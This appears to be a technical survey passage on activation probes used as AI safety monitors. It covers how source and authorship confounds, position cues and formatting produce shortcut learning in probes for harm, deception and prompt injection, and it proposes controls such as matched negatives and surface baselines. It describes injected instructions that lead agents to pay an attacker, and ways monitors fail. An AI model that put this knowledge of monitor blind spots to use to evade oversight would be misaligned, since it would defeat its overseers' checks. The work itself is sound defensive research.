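The control deserves a lot of weight because it rules out formatting as the explanation. But the replacement turns all came from one much smaller model, so they probably also differed from the originals in quality and style. Replacements from a model of similar ability would test authorship more cleanly. The experiment also covered only entropy and surprise, so it is still unknown whether the directions for harm or deception change as much.

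### Authorship or surprise

A model's own text consists of tokens that it considered likely, so lower entropy on such text might reflect predictability and have nothing to do with authorship. G. and Lindsey found support for part of this account. They took a fixed context with entropy H, appended one token with surprise S, and measured the new entropy H′. The change followed a roughly straight line:

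(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β.

The difference S − H is how much more surprising the token was than expected. The slope a was similar for the chat model in chat format and for both the chat and base models on web text. The constant β was strongly negative only in chat format, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

Surprise also had a causal effect on output entropy, which rose when the researchers pushed activations towards higher surprise and fell when they pushed them towards lower surprise. Pushing along the entropy direction they had found on the model's own text changed output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat contexts, over a range where a causal direction should have changed it by about 0.93. So each unsurprising token could make the next prediction a little more confident, and low entropy could build up over a reply without the model recording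 who wrote it.

Surprise does not seem to be the full explanation, though. The near-zero cosines come from comparing activations at equal levels of surprise or entropy, so a difference in the amount of either cannot explain them. Something else about the model's own text, whether authorship or style, changes the encoding.

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) provide further evidence in *LLM Self-Recognition* that activations contain information beyond average surprise. They had four models summarise BBC articles in one or two sentences, then trained a linear classifier on each model's activations to distinguish its summaries from those written by people. Without the prompt, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.99 or higher for every model, after rounding. Perplexity, which is the exponential of average surprise, reached only 0.32 to 0.52. Because people wrote all the other summaries, the classifier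 may have detected machine writing in general rather than the model's own.

### What models report about their own text

Asking a model whether it wrote a text gives a much weaker signal. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct (2024)* found that the chat model could tell its own text from human text in three of four datasets, while the base model could not. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below the 90% baseline when asked whether they had written a text, and their accuracy came largely from answering "no". When asked which of ten models had written it, they scored close to the 10% expected from guessing.

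Such reports can also rely on information other than the entropy effect. G. and Lindsey told Llama that researchers might have written the start of its reply, a technique known as prefilling, and asked it afterwards whether they had. When they prefilled the reply to "Think of a food" with text about haggis, Llama usually identified the prefill. They then replaced the keys and values stored for the user's message, which later tokens read through attention, with those from "Describe haggis". Across five topics, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight topics, the opposite replacement could make Llama report a prefill that had never happened.

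The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the reply was complete, just before the verdict. Llama therefore seems to compare the reply with a stored intention only when it has to answer the question. When the researchers split the effect of the replacement into a part along the entropy and surprise directions and a part orthogonal to them, only the orthogonal part changed the verdict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes models checking text against their earlier intentions.

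This separation may not hold for every kind of report. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama whether it had written short summaries. Pushing early-layer activations along an entropy direction moved the probability of the answer "Me" from about 0.99 to about 0.05, for both Llama's summaries and human ones. Most of the effect came from the tokens before the summary. When G. changed activations only on the summary's own tokens, a strong push in either direction made Llama deny writing its own summaries. Entropy can therefore influence an authorship claim, but low entropy is not enough to produce one. Llama's entropy was very low on famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it almost never claimed to have written them.

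### Prefill awareness

Safety evaluations often insert text, called a prefill, into a model's turn to see how the model continues it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) defines prefill awareness as the ability to distinguish assistant-side text that someone else supplied or altered from text the model itself produced in the current conversation. The paper measures detection, which is whether the model correctly identifies the text as not its own when asked, and resistance, which is whether its continuation departs from the inserted text and returns to its usual behaviour.

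A model may refuse to continue a harmful prefill because the text is harmful, without noticing that it came from elsewhere. To test recognition separately from refusal, the researchers wrote 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for or against the model's usual choice in its reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn.

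Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on where they were, and never flagged untampered text. It resisted 48.6% of opposing insertions in its reasoning. Across all models and conditions, detection accuracy and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08), and Opus 4.5 did one without the other in 32% to 40% of trials. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models were much more likely to detect it, but there was little consistent effect on their resistance. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference. A model that changes course after a prefill therefore may not have recognised the prefill.

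Wang and colleagues also tested 14 models on conversations from public datasets, with some assistant turns replaced. Opus 4.6 did best at telling original turns from replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80. The original turns also came from the datasets, so this test measures whether a model notices a replacement and gives little evidence about whether it recognises its own writing. When the researchers asked the models only to continue the conversations, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever mentioned that a turn was not theirs.

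Incidental cues can make a model seem better at recognizing its own text than it is. One evaluation tool had inserted hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited those tags as evidence that the messages were not its own. Removing the tags substantially changed how often Opus 4.5 said it had not written the text. Some models were also more likely to say a coding attempt was their own if it had succeeded.

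### Probes trained on replies from elsewhere

None of these experiments tested a safety probe, so the following is an inference. Suppose the deceptive replies in a probe's training set are prefilled or come from another model, while the honest ones are the monitored model's own. The probe can then score well by distinguishing the model's own text from other text. In real use, every reply is the model's own, so a probe that relies on this shortcut would classify deceptive replies as honest. Its low false-positive rate would still look reassuring.

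Taking both classes from another model removes that shortcut, but the probe may still learn the direction that encodes deception in other models' text, which may differ from the direction that encodes it in the monitored model's own replies. Similarly, one hypothesis from Anthropic researchers is that lie detectors fail on new kinds of lies because they learn the wrong features when trained on lies the model did not produce itself.

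Replies that the monitored model wrote itself can cause the same problem if the prompt has changed. A builder might instruct the model to lie, save the lie, and delete the instruction before recording activations so that the probe can't detect the instruction. The haggis experiment suggests that the model will then process the saved reply partly as if it came from elsewhere.

The builder can do a first check with a small set of labelled replies that the monitored model generated, recorded with their original prompts. If the probe ranks other models' replies well but these poorly, the builder can fit a second direction on part of the set and compute its cosine similarity with the probe's direction. If the similarity is low, and stays low when the builder refits both directions on different samples, that would suggest the model encodes the property differently in its own text.

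## Building training data in which the source does not predict the label

The builder of a probe usually can't remove source signals from a model's activations, but can choose the probe's training examples. Like authorship, a dataset, chat role or format stops predicting the label once it makes up the same share of the harmful and the harmless examples. Builders often can't achieve full balance, but a short calculation shows how much partial balance helps, which depends heavily on how they fit the probe.

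### A worked example

Suppose an activation follows the formula

x = y·u + 3s·v + noise,

where y is the label (+1 for harmful, −1 for harmless), s is the source (+1 for machine, −1 for human), and u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so the source signal is three times as strong as the harm signal. A probe that reads only u is right 84% of the time. This is Φ(1), the share of a normal curve that lies below one standard deviation above its mean. When source and label are unrelated, no probe can do better.

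Now suppose every harmful training text is machine-written and every harmless one is human-written. The harmful activations average u + 3v and the harmless ones −u − 3v, so the difference of means points along u + 3v. Other standard linear methods find the same direction, because harmfulness and source always vary together in the training data. Each class average lies √(1² + 3²) = 3.16 standard deviations from the midpoint, so training accuracy is Φ(3.16) = 99.9%.

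On new texts whose source is unrelated to the label, the same probe does no better than chance, with an accuracy of about 50%. With its direction scaled to length 1, harmful machine texts still score (1 + 9)/3.16 = 3.16 on average. Harmful human texts score (1 − 9)/3.16 = −2.53 on average, which is far on the wrong side, so the probe classifies only 0.6% of them correctly.

Suppose the builder then finds enough counterexamples that source and label agree in only 75% of the training texts, a correlation of 0.5. The average of s among harmful texts falls from 1 to 0.5, and the difference-of-means direction becomes u + 1.5v. Harmful machine texts now score (1 + 4.5)/1.80 = 3.05 and harmful human texts score (1 − 4.5)/1.80 = −1.94. The probe correctly classifies 99.9% of the harmful machine texts but only 2.6% of the harmful human texts, or 51% overall, so the counterexamples made almost no difference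 even though they were a quarter of the training data.

Linear discriminant analysis uses the same data much better. It corrects the difference of means for how much activations vary within each class:

θ = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ is the within-class covariance. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) applies both formulas to activations of Llama-3.1-8B. In the worked example, the variance along u is 1, from the noise alone. Along v it is 1 + 9 × (1 − 0.5²) = 7.75, because each class now contains both sources. The direction becomes u + (1.5/7.75)v, or u + 0.19v. Harmful machine texts score 1.55 and harmful human texts 0.41, so the probe gets 94% and 66% of them right, and 80% overall.

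The table gives the accuracy on new texts, with source and label unrelated, after training on different mixtures.

| Source and label agree in training | Correlation | Difference of means | Linear discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of texts | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 62% | 84% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 51% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Adding some decorrelated data helps only if the fitting method can use it. The counterexamples show that v varies a lot within a class, which a difference of means ignores. Logistic regression ends up with nearly the same direction as linear discriminant analysis here. But real activations have thousands of numbers, and a covariance matrix for 4,096 of them has more than eight million distinct entries, so a small dataset gives a poor estimate of it. A builder who knows each text's source can more simply average the human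 and machine texts of each class separately and weight the two averages equally. The effect of the source then cancels out, and even a difference of means gets back to 84%.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in real activations. The researchers generated 382,459 sentences with known sentiment, subject area, tense and voice, and oversampled some combinations, such as positive sentences about science, to correlate two properties. Logistic-regression probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B recovered the properties about equally well at training correlations up to 0.5, and less well at higher ones. In a safety dataset, the decline could start at a lower or higher correlation, depending on how strong the source signal is compared with the harm signal.

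### Matched negatives for prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or file, and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of its user's request. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes on six open models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, two Nemotron models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B) to detect such instructions. They collected about 23,000 runs per model in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel-booking applications.

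The standard way of labelling agent runs gives the probe an easy shortcut. Each moment just before the agent acts is one example, labelled positive if the agent has just read injected text and negative otherwise. All the examples come from attacked runs, so the negatives are earlier or later moments in those runs. The probe can tell them from the positives by their position and by how much text the agent has just read.

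To test how well these differences alone predict the label, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers and no activations. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the step number, and three give the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications from the training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The standard probes reached 0.97 to 1.00.

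The researchers then built matched cases for each attack. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacked file also contains a formatted block, signed with the user's name, that tells the agent to send a transaction to the attacker's account. Everything else in the prompt stays the same in these variants:

- The clean twin is the same moment in a run without an attack, when the file contains only the bill.
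- The harmless look-alike keeps the block and the signature, but the message says that a planning review has moved to Friday.
- The plain-text attack keeps the attacker's request and drops the block around it.
- The harmless instruction is a sentence for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. No probe trained on these.

At the default probability threshold of 0.5, the standard probe flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes on different tasks in applications it had trained on. The new probe, whose training data also included clean twins, look-alikes, plain-text attacks and all other moments of the clean runs, flagged 17% and 11%. Part of this drop comes from changing the classifier to a regularised logistic regression, which flagged 59% and 95% when trained on the standard data. The new data accounts for the rest, though it enlarged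 the training set by only about a tenth.

Kale and Vishwanath also added each ingredient separately. They used the same classifier at a fixed layer, so the first row differs slightly from the figures above. The first three columns of results are for familiar applications and the last is for new ones.

| Added to the standard data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks caught, new applications |
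|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| Clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% | 83% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% | 76% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% | 60% |
| Plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% | 87% | 89% |
| Twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% | 56% |
| Everything | 17% | 11% | 33% | 58% |

Clean twins remove most of the position shortcut and look-alikes remove most of the formatting shortcut, but neither can replace the other. Taking the clean examples from the same moments as the attacks also matters, since the same number of clean moments from elsewhere helped much less.

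### What the matched negatives cost

In new applications, the probe with matched negatives caught 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, while the standard probe caught 95%. The table suggests that the look-alikes cause most of this loss. The loss is partly due to the threshold, because the probe with matched negatives gives lower scores overall in new applications. That probe was better than the standard one at ranking plain-text attacks above their clean twins, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78.

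Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how a team sets its threshold. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, Kale and Vishwanath's probe caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in new applications, and the standard probe caught 80%. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, their probe caught 74% and the standard probe caught 87%. That threshold is strict enough to exceed the scores of most clean twins, so the standard probe's shortcut does little damage. A team may therefore gain nothing from matched negatives in a new application if it can set the threshold on its own traffic and that traffic contains few harmless instructions.

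The headline figures also overstate how broadly the repair works. All the look-alikes in the training data used one attack format. When the researchers put harmless notices into two other formats, one starting with "TODO:" and one imitating a system message, the repaired probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained without the look-alikes. AgentDojo also reuses the attacker's bank account or e-mail address within an application, so a probe can learn to recognise that string.

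Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a stronger form of this limit in classifiers that read text instead of activations. They added 419 harmless prompts with injection-like wording to the training data. False alarms on similar prompts written for the benchmark fell from 48% to 0.1% for their best detector, but false alarms on security-related prompts from three public collections of instructions and conversations fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no systematic difference. Harmless prompts with injection-like wording from the monitored traffic might work better, but Shire and Kim did not test that.

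### How many kinds of example a probe needs

More examples of one kind did not help Shire and Kim's detector with another kind. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) examines when one kind of example can replace another. It uses three probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT, trained on conversations written by four language models. The probes detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each of the fourteen test sets represents one kind of conversation, such as a doctor talking to a patient or an agent calling a tool.

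For each test set, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUROC after n training examples,

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

where L is the starting level, U the level the curve approaches and k its steepness. The half-gain size m is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total improvement. The table compares training on the kind of conversation in the test set with training on all kinds mixed, using generated examples unless stated otherwise. The figures are medians.

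| | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, same kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain left without the same kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC on the other kinds after training on one | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| The same with real examples | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

A probe learns any single kind of instruction quickly, but the instruction probe needs far more data when its training set mixes kinds, because examples of one kind help little on tests of another. Cutting the mixed training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.06 for the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes, and by 0.08 to 0.21 for the instruction probes.

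The common advice to prefer many topics over many examples therefore needs refining. Including every kind is a sensible precaution, but how many examples of each the probe needs depends on how well the kinds transfer. For K kinds, Checkervarty estimates how many times more mixed examples a probe needs than examples of the right kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T),

where T is the AUROC on the other kinds after training on one. With six kinds and T = 0.59, R is 5.1, close to the measured 4.7 for real instruction examples. With T = 0.80, from generated examples, R is 3.0, although the measured value was about 6. Synthetic kinds seem to resemble one another more than real ones do, so an estimate from synthetic data alone can be too low. The rule came within a factor of two on twelve of fourteen test sets with real examples, and on eight of thirteen with generated ones.

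Using varied kinds of training examples does not remove a source signal that is present in all of them. Variety removes a topic shortcut only if each topic appears in both classes. For this reason, most of Checkervarty's harmful-reply test sets and all of the instruction test sets pair two replies to the same user message. Even then, the replies can differ in some other way that reveals the class. In one instruction set, every negative example is a stock refusal, and a probe trained on the set's real examples performed near chance on every other kind of example, probably because it had learned to recognize refusals.

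### Who writes the two classes

Pairing by topic also fails if a different author writes each half of the pair. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety monitor trained partly on such pairs. A model modified to ignore safety rules writes the harmful prompt, and an aligned model writes a harmless one on a similar topic. The shared vocabulary makes it harder for the probe to rely on particular words, but the author perfectly predicts the label in these pairs. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a classifier identified with 98% accuracy which of ten models had written a text. SingProbe's probe could therefore probably use authorship as a shortcut, though it may not.

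If the same model writes the examples for both classes, the source does not predict the label. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had GPT-4o write both their high-stakes and their low-stakes examples. When they asked for examples directly, the results tended to contain words that gave away the label. So they first had GPT-4o generate situations, then write requests for each one in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also trained a classifier on word counts and removed examples that it could label too easily from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

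The benefit of that last step is uncertain. Checkervarty applied a similar word filter to 43 training sets from a procedure in which models searched for a probe's mistakes, and AUROC changed by an average of −0.0001. Those sets may have contained fewer giveaway words already, so filtering may still have helped with GPT-4o's first drafts.

If a single generator writes all the training texts, it can still write differently when asked for a harmful text than when asked for a harmless one. The training data then also lacks human writing. In the worked example, the probe gives no weight to a source that never varies, but only because u and v are perpendicular. In real activations the two directions can overlap. Switching to human text then shifts every score and changes the false-positive rate, as the e-mail format did in the earlier example of ten prompts.

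Having several models each write examples of both classes adds variety without letting the author predict the label. Checkervarty combined small sets from four models, and the high-stakes probe's average AUROC rose from 0.84 with one generator to 0.94 with all four. The harmful-reply probe barely changed. For instruction following, the probe trained on the combined set did worse on four of six test sets than the one trained only on Llama-3.3-70B's examples.

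### Rewriting texts in pairs

A builder who has real harmful texts can ask a model to rewrite each one as a harmless version that keeps the topic and much of the structure. If the harmful originals stay unchanged, only the harmless texts are rewrites, so the same model has to rewrite both classes, with instructions that are as similar as possible. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses rewrites for a related purpose, so that test prompts and ordinary prompts both appear in both formats.

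Rewriting hides some traces of the original author. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, a word-based classifier was 98.7% accurate at identifying which of seven models had written a passage. Its accuracy fell to 96.7% after translation into another language and back, 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style. Guessing would give about 14%. The machine texts were still easy to tell from the human ones.

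*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that paraphrasing may not remove the signals of a text's source. Its classifiers identified which model wrote a text about as accurately from paraphrases and translations as from the originals, and did worse only on summaries. The classifiers were trained on the rewritten texts, so they could learn whatever traces of the source remained, and a safety probe trained on rewritten texts could learn them too.

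The rewriting model also leaves its own style in the text. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), a detector trained only on Qwen's rewrites separated Gemini's rewrites from original texts with an AUROC of 0.80, so using different rewriters for different classes or datasets would not hide which texts were rewritten. Rewriting every training text prevents this style from predicting the label, but the probe is then never trained on original text.

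The pairs in all six of Wu and Wei's datasets differ only in the words that decide the label, which leaves fewer differences in style for a probe to learn. A true statement that someone served in the United States Army becomes false when "Marine Corps" replaces "Army". But if the same replacement words recur across many pairs, a probe can learn those words.

### A few real positives

A team may have only a handful of real cases of misbehaviour but thousands of ordinary examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether that is enough to train a probe. They used 1 to 10 positive examples to train probes for spam e-mails on Gemma-2-9b and for dishonest answers on Llama-3.3-70B. Using many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) rather than the same number as positives raised the AUROC of the five best probes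 by about 0.05 on average. With 50 or more positives, the advantage almost disappeared.

The extra negatives did not clearly help on spam from another source. With 1 to 10 positive e-mails, the AUROC on text messages rose by 0.012, but the share of spam caught at a false-positive rate of 1% fell by 3 percentage points. A few real positives do not have a generator's style, but they may share a user, topic or format by chance. Thousands of negatives without that shared feature then make it look like a reliable sign of misbehaviour. The best negatives are ordinary examples from the same users, tasks and period as the positives.

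Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam from the real examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. Using 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse on average, and the researchers suspect that the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. Some of the generated e-mails were also very similar to one another.

The make-up of the data supports their suspicion. All the synthetic texts were positive, so after doubling they made up half of the positives and none of the negatives. By the earlier formula for authorship shortcuts, a probe that detects synthetic text perfectly but cannot detect spam would reach an AUROC of 0.75. With ten times the original number of positives, it would reach 0.95. Probes that compare a text with the average of each class got much worse with more synthetic text, while ordinary linear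 probes still improved a little, roughly as expected from the worked example. A builder who needs synthetic positives can use the same model to generate negatives from real ones, in the same proportion.

Real examples can also supplement a synthetic set that covers both classes. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe by adding just 32 examples, half high-stakes and half low-stakes, from the kind of data it would monitor. Even with 256 real examples, training on both real and synthetic data gave better results than training on the real examples alone.

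## Checking whether the score can be reached without the model

Even balanced training data can contain cues that its builder did not think of. Three ways to check for them are to train classifiers without the activations, to shuffle the labels, and to run the probe on harmless texts that look like the harmful ones. Only the third needs new data, but it is also the only one that tests what the probe itself responds to.

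### Surface baselines

A surface baseline uses the same labels and train-test split as the probe. Its features can be anything computable without running the model, such as length, position in the conversation, number of tool calls or subject area. A baseline with seven such features nearly matched Kale and Vishwanath's standard prompt-injection probes.

Researchers usually test word counts with a separate classifier, a logistic regression on TF-IDF values, which measure how often each word occurs in a text but give less weight to words that occur in most texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) combines single words and pairs of neighbouring words with features such as the number of digits, commas and capitalised words. It reports the probe's accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline.

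Comparing a probe with several baselines helps, because a weak baseline makes the probe look better than it is. On one set of prompts in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), a baseline using single words got an AUROC of 0.679, and one using sequences of three to five characters got 0.728. The number of training labels also matters. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a baseline using word counts detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.836 after training on 500 labels and 0.904 after training on about 5,000. Running the baseline again with all available labels therefore shows more fully how well the wording alone predicts the label.

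A probe's score is weak evidence of what the probe detects if a baseline without the model's activations scores almost as well. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect flattering or overly agreeable replies. On Gemma-3-12B's replies, a baseline using word counts scored 0.91 to 0.97, and the probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. These probes may rely on wording, but two classifiers can reach the same score using different information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more direct measurement, which compares a classifier trained on the baseline's features with one trained on those features plus the activations. The difference in performance shows how much the activations add, but not which information a probe trained on activations alone would use.

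A probe can outperform a word-count baseline and still rely on the text's source, because word counts miss word order and much of an author's style, and activations contain both. Testing on texts with misleading cues helps check for this. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict what capabilities a request calls for. They were 94% accurate on the main test, against 86% for the best text classifier. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the figures were 60% and 39%. The probes' larger lead on these requests is good evidence that they used more than the text classifiers did, although their own drop in accuracy suggests that they used some of the same cues.

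### Shuffled labels

Retraining the probe on randomly shuffled labels shows what score the procedure produces when there is nothing to learn. Repeating the shuffle several times also shows how much the score can vary by chance on a small test set. But a full shuffle cannot expose a shortcut, as the AdvBench and Alpaca example showed. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports both a shuffled-label check and a word-count baseline for a probe that distinguishes ten emotions. The probe was 63.6% accurate, compared with 10.6% for the shuffled version and 54.6% for word counts. Word counts alone were therefore enough to reach 44 of the 53 percentage points by which the probe beat the shuffled version.

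A restricted shuffle is more informative. Suppose 80 of 100 short texts are harmful and 20 of 100 long ones are. If the builder shuffles labels only among texts of similar length, most short texts are still labeled harmful, and a probe that uses only length still gets an AUROC of 0.80. A real probe that scores 0.85 beats that baseline by only 0.05, compared with 0.35 over a baseline of 0.50.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used this method on activations from a model's written reasoning. Their probes predicted whether copying an activation into a run without reasoning would produce the right answer. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. When the researchers shuffled labels only within each position, the average AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.552, versus 0.836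 with the real labels, so position explains little of the probes' score.

The same method correctly flags AdvBench and Alpaca. Each dataset has only one label, so shuffling labels within it changes nothing and the control scores exactly as well as the probe. The control's score is still only a warning sign, because it may not measure the confounder's contribution correctly. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) showed that restricted shuffles do so only if the confounder accounts for the entire link between features and labels.

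| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline close to the probe | The test does not require a model's activations | Whether the probe uses the same cues |
| Baseline far below the probe | Activations add something these features miss | Whether that is harm, style or another cue |
| Shuffled labels give chance | The score is not explained by fitting noise | Whether the probe uses a shortcut |
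| Harmless look-alikes score like attacks | Shared features are enough for a high score | Whether harm has a smaller effect too |
| Harmless look-alikes score much lower | The probe responds to something the look-alikes lack | Whether this holds for other formats |

### Gibberish with a score of 0.998

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran all three kinds of check on probes for prompt injection. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads screenshots as well as text. At one step of each task, they inserted an attacker's instruction in a banner on the screenshot, in the text describing the page's elements, or in a tool's output. They trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each placement and tested it on 20 tasks. The AUROC was 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for page text and 0.771 for tool output.

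Li and colleagues' metadata baseline used four numbers: the step, the number of steps in the task, the prompt's length, and how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. It reached 1.000 on both kinds of text injection and 0.614 on banners. The perfect score is partly built in, because inserted text always makes a prompt longer than its clean version. A monitor in real use has no clean version, so Li and colleagues recommend leaving out that feature for ordinary logs. The baseline shows that the test was flawed, but it doesn't show how the probes worked. Their text probes scored far below the baseline, so they cannot have made full use of the length difference.

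When the researchers inserted harmless text of roughly the same length at the same step, the probes usually scored it higher than the attack, with an AUROC of about 0.36 for both kinds of text injection.

To make controls for the banners, the researchers changed only the content and kept the same screenshot, position, font and colour. They scored these controls with the original banner probe.

| Banner | AUROC against clean pages | AUROC of attacks against this banner |
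|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

Gibberish triggered the probe as reliably as attacks did, so the 0.998 score is not evidence that the probe detects malicious content. The probe may still detect some, since attacks scored higher than harmless instructions in 18 of 20 pairs, though the researchers used only five different harmless instructions. With 20 test tasks, the 95% interval for attacks against gibberish runs from 0.33 to 0.65, so a moderate difference is possible. The gibberish also kept the attack's punctuation and capital letters, so the probe could be responding to those or just to dense text.

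This probe passed the shuffled-label check: when trained on shuffled labels, it fitted its training data perfectly but scored 0.492 on the test. It also seemed to pass an earlier test with harmless banners, which scored only 0.537 against clean pages. That made the probe look specific to attacks, but the banners differed from the attacks in colour, length and wording. A poorly matched control like this can be worse than none, because it gives false reassurance.

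Li and colleagues propose reporting a metadata baseline for each kind of injection, direct comparisons between attacks and all three banner controls, and confidence intervals computed by resampling whole tasks, because steps within a task are similar. Under their rules, a paper may state that a probe distinguishes clean pages from a particular attack on a particular dataset, but not that it detects malicious content if the metadata baseline matches the probe or the interval for attacks against gibberish includes 0.5. They call the protocol a candidate because they added these controls after seeing the 0.998 result and tested them on one model.

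### Harmful wording without the harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, changed the harm in prompts but kept the sentence structure. They trained probes on the last token's activation in Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, using pairs of one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, reached 94% to 98%.

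The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in four datasets with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned prompts as harmless. This is much stronger evidence than the word-count comparison, because it shows that the probes still flag most of the prompts after the harm is removed. The training data contained no harmless prompts with this structure, so training did not require the probes to tell harmful and harmless versions apart.

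When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional patterns, such as typical ways of phrasing a request. Authorship could also have contributed, because a language model wrote the instructions in Alpaca, the source of the harmless training examples, and GPT-4o's paraphrasing may have made the cleaned prompts more like them. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts too would help separate the explanations. If the probes stopped flagging the paraphrased versions, they would be responding to style.

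The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process. When asked directly, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of prompts from four ordinary datasets. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harmfulness but the probes do not use that understanding. This is plausible, but the four datasets do not include the cleaned prompts, on which the probes did worst.

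### Prompts written to defeat keywords

Unlike those probes, Tsatsos's were trained on safe prompts with alarming words. XSTest pairs its 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones that use similar vocabulary, so "kill" appears in both classes. Tsatsos trained logistic-regression probes on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families and always tested them on a type of prompt left out of training, together with its unsafe counterpart.

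The probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text classifier and 0.508 for length alone. They beat the text classifier in every test round for every model. Activations therefore contain information about harm that these baselines miss, and a probe can learn it from suitable examples.

The probes lost much of that lead on an independent set from OR-Bench, a benchmark of excessive refusals. The set has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are not, and 655 toxic ones. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, a lead of 0.03 to 0.20. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. The labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process, so some apparent false alarms may be labelling errors.

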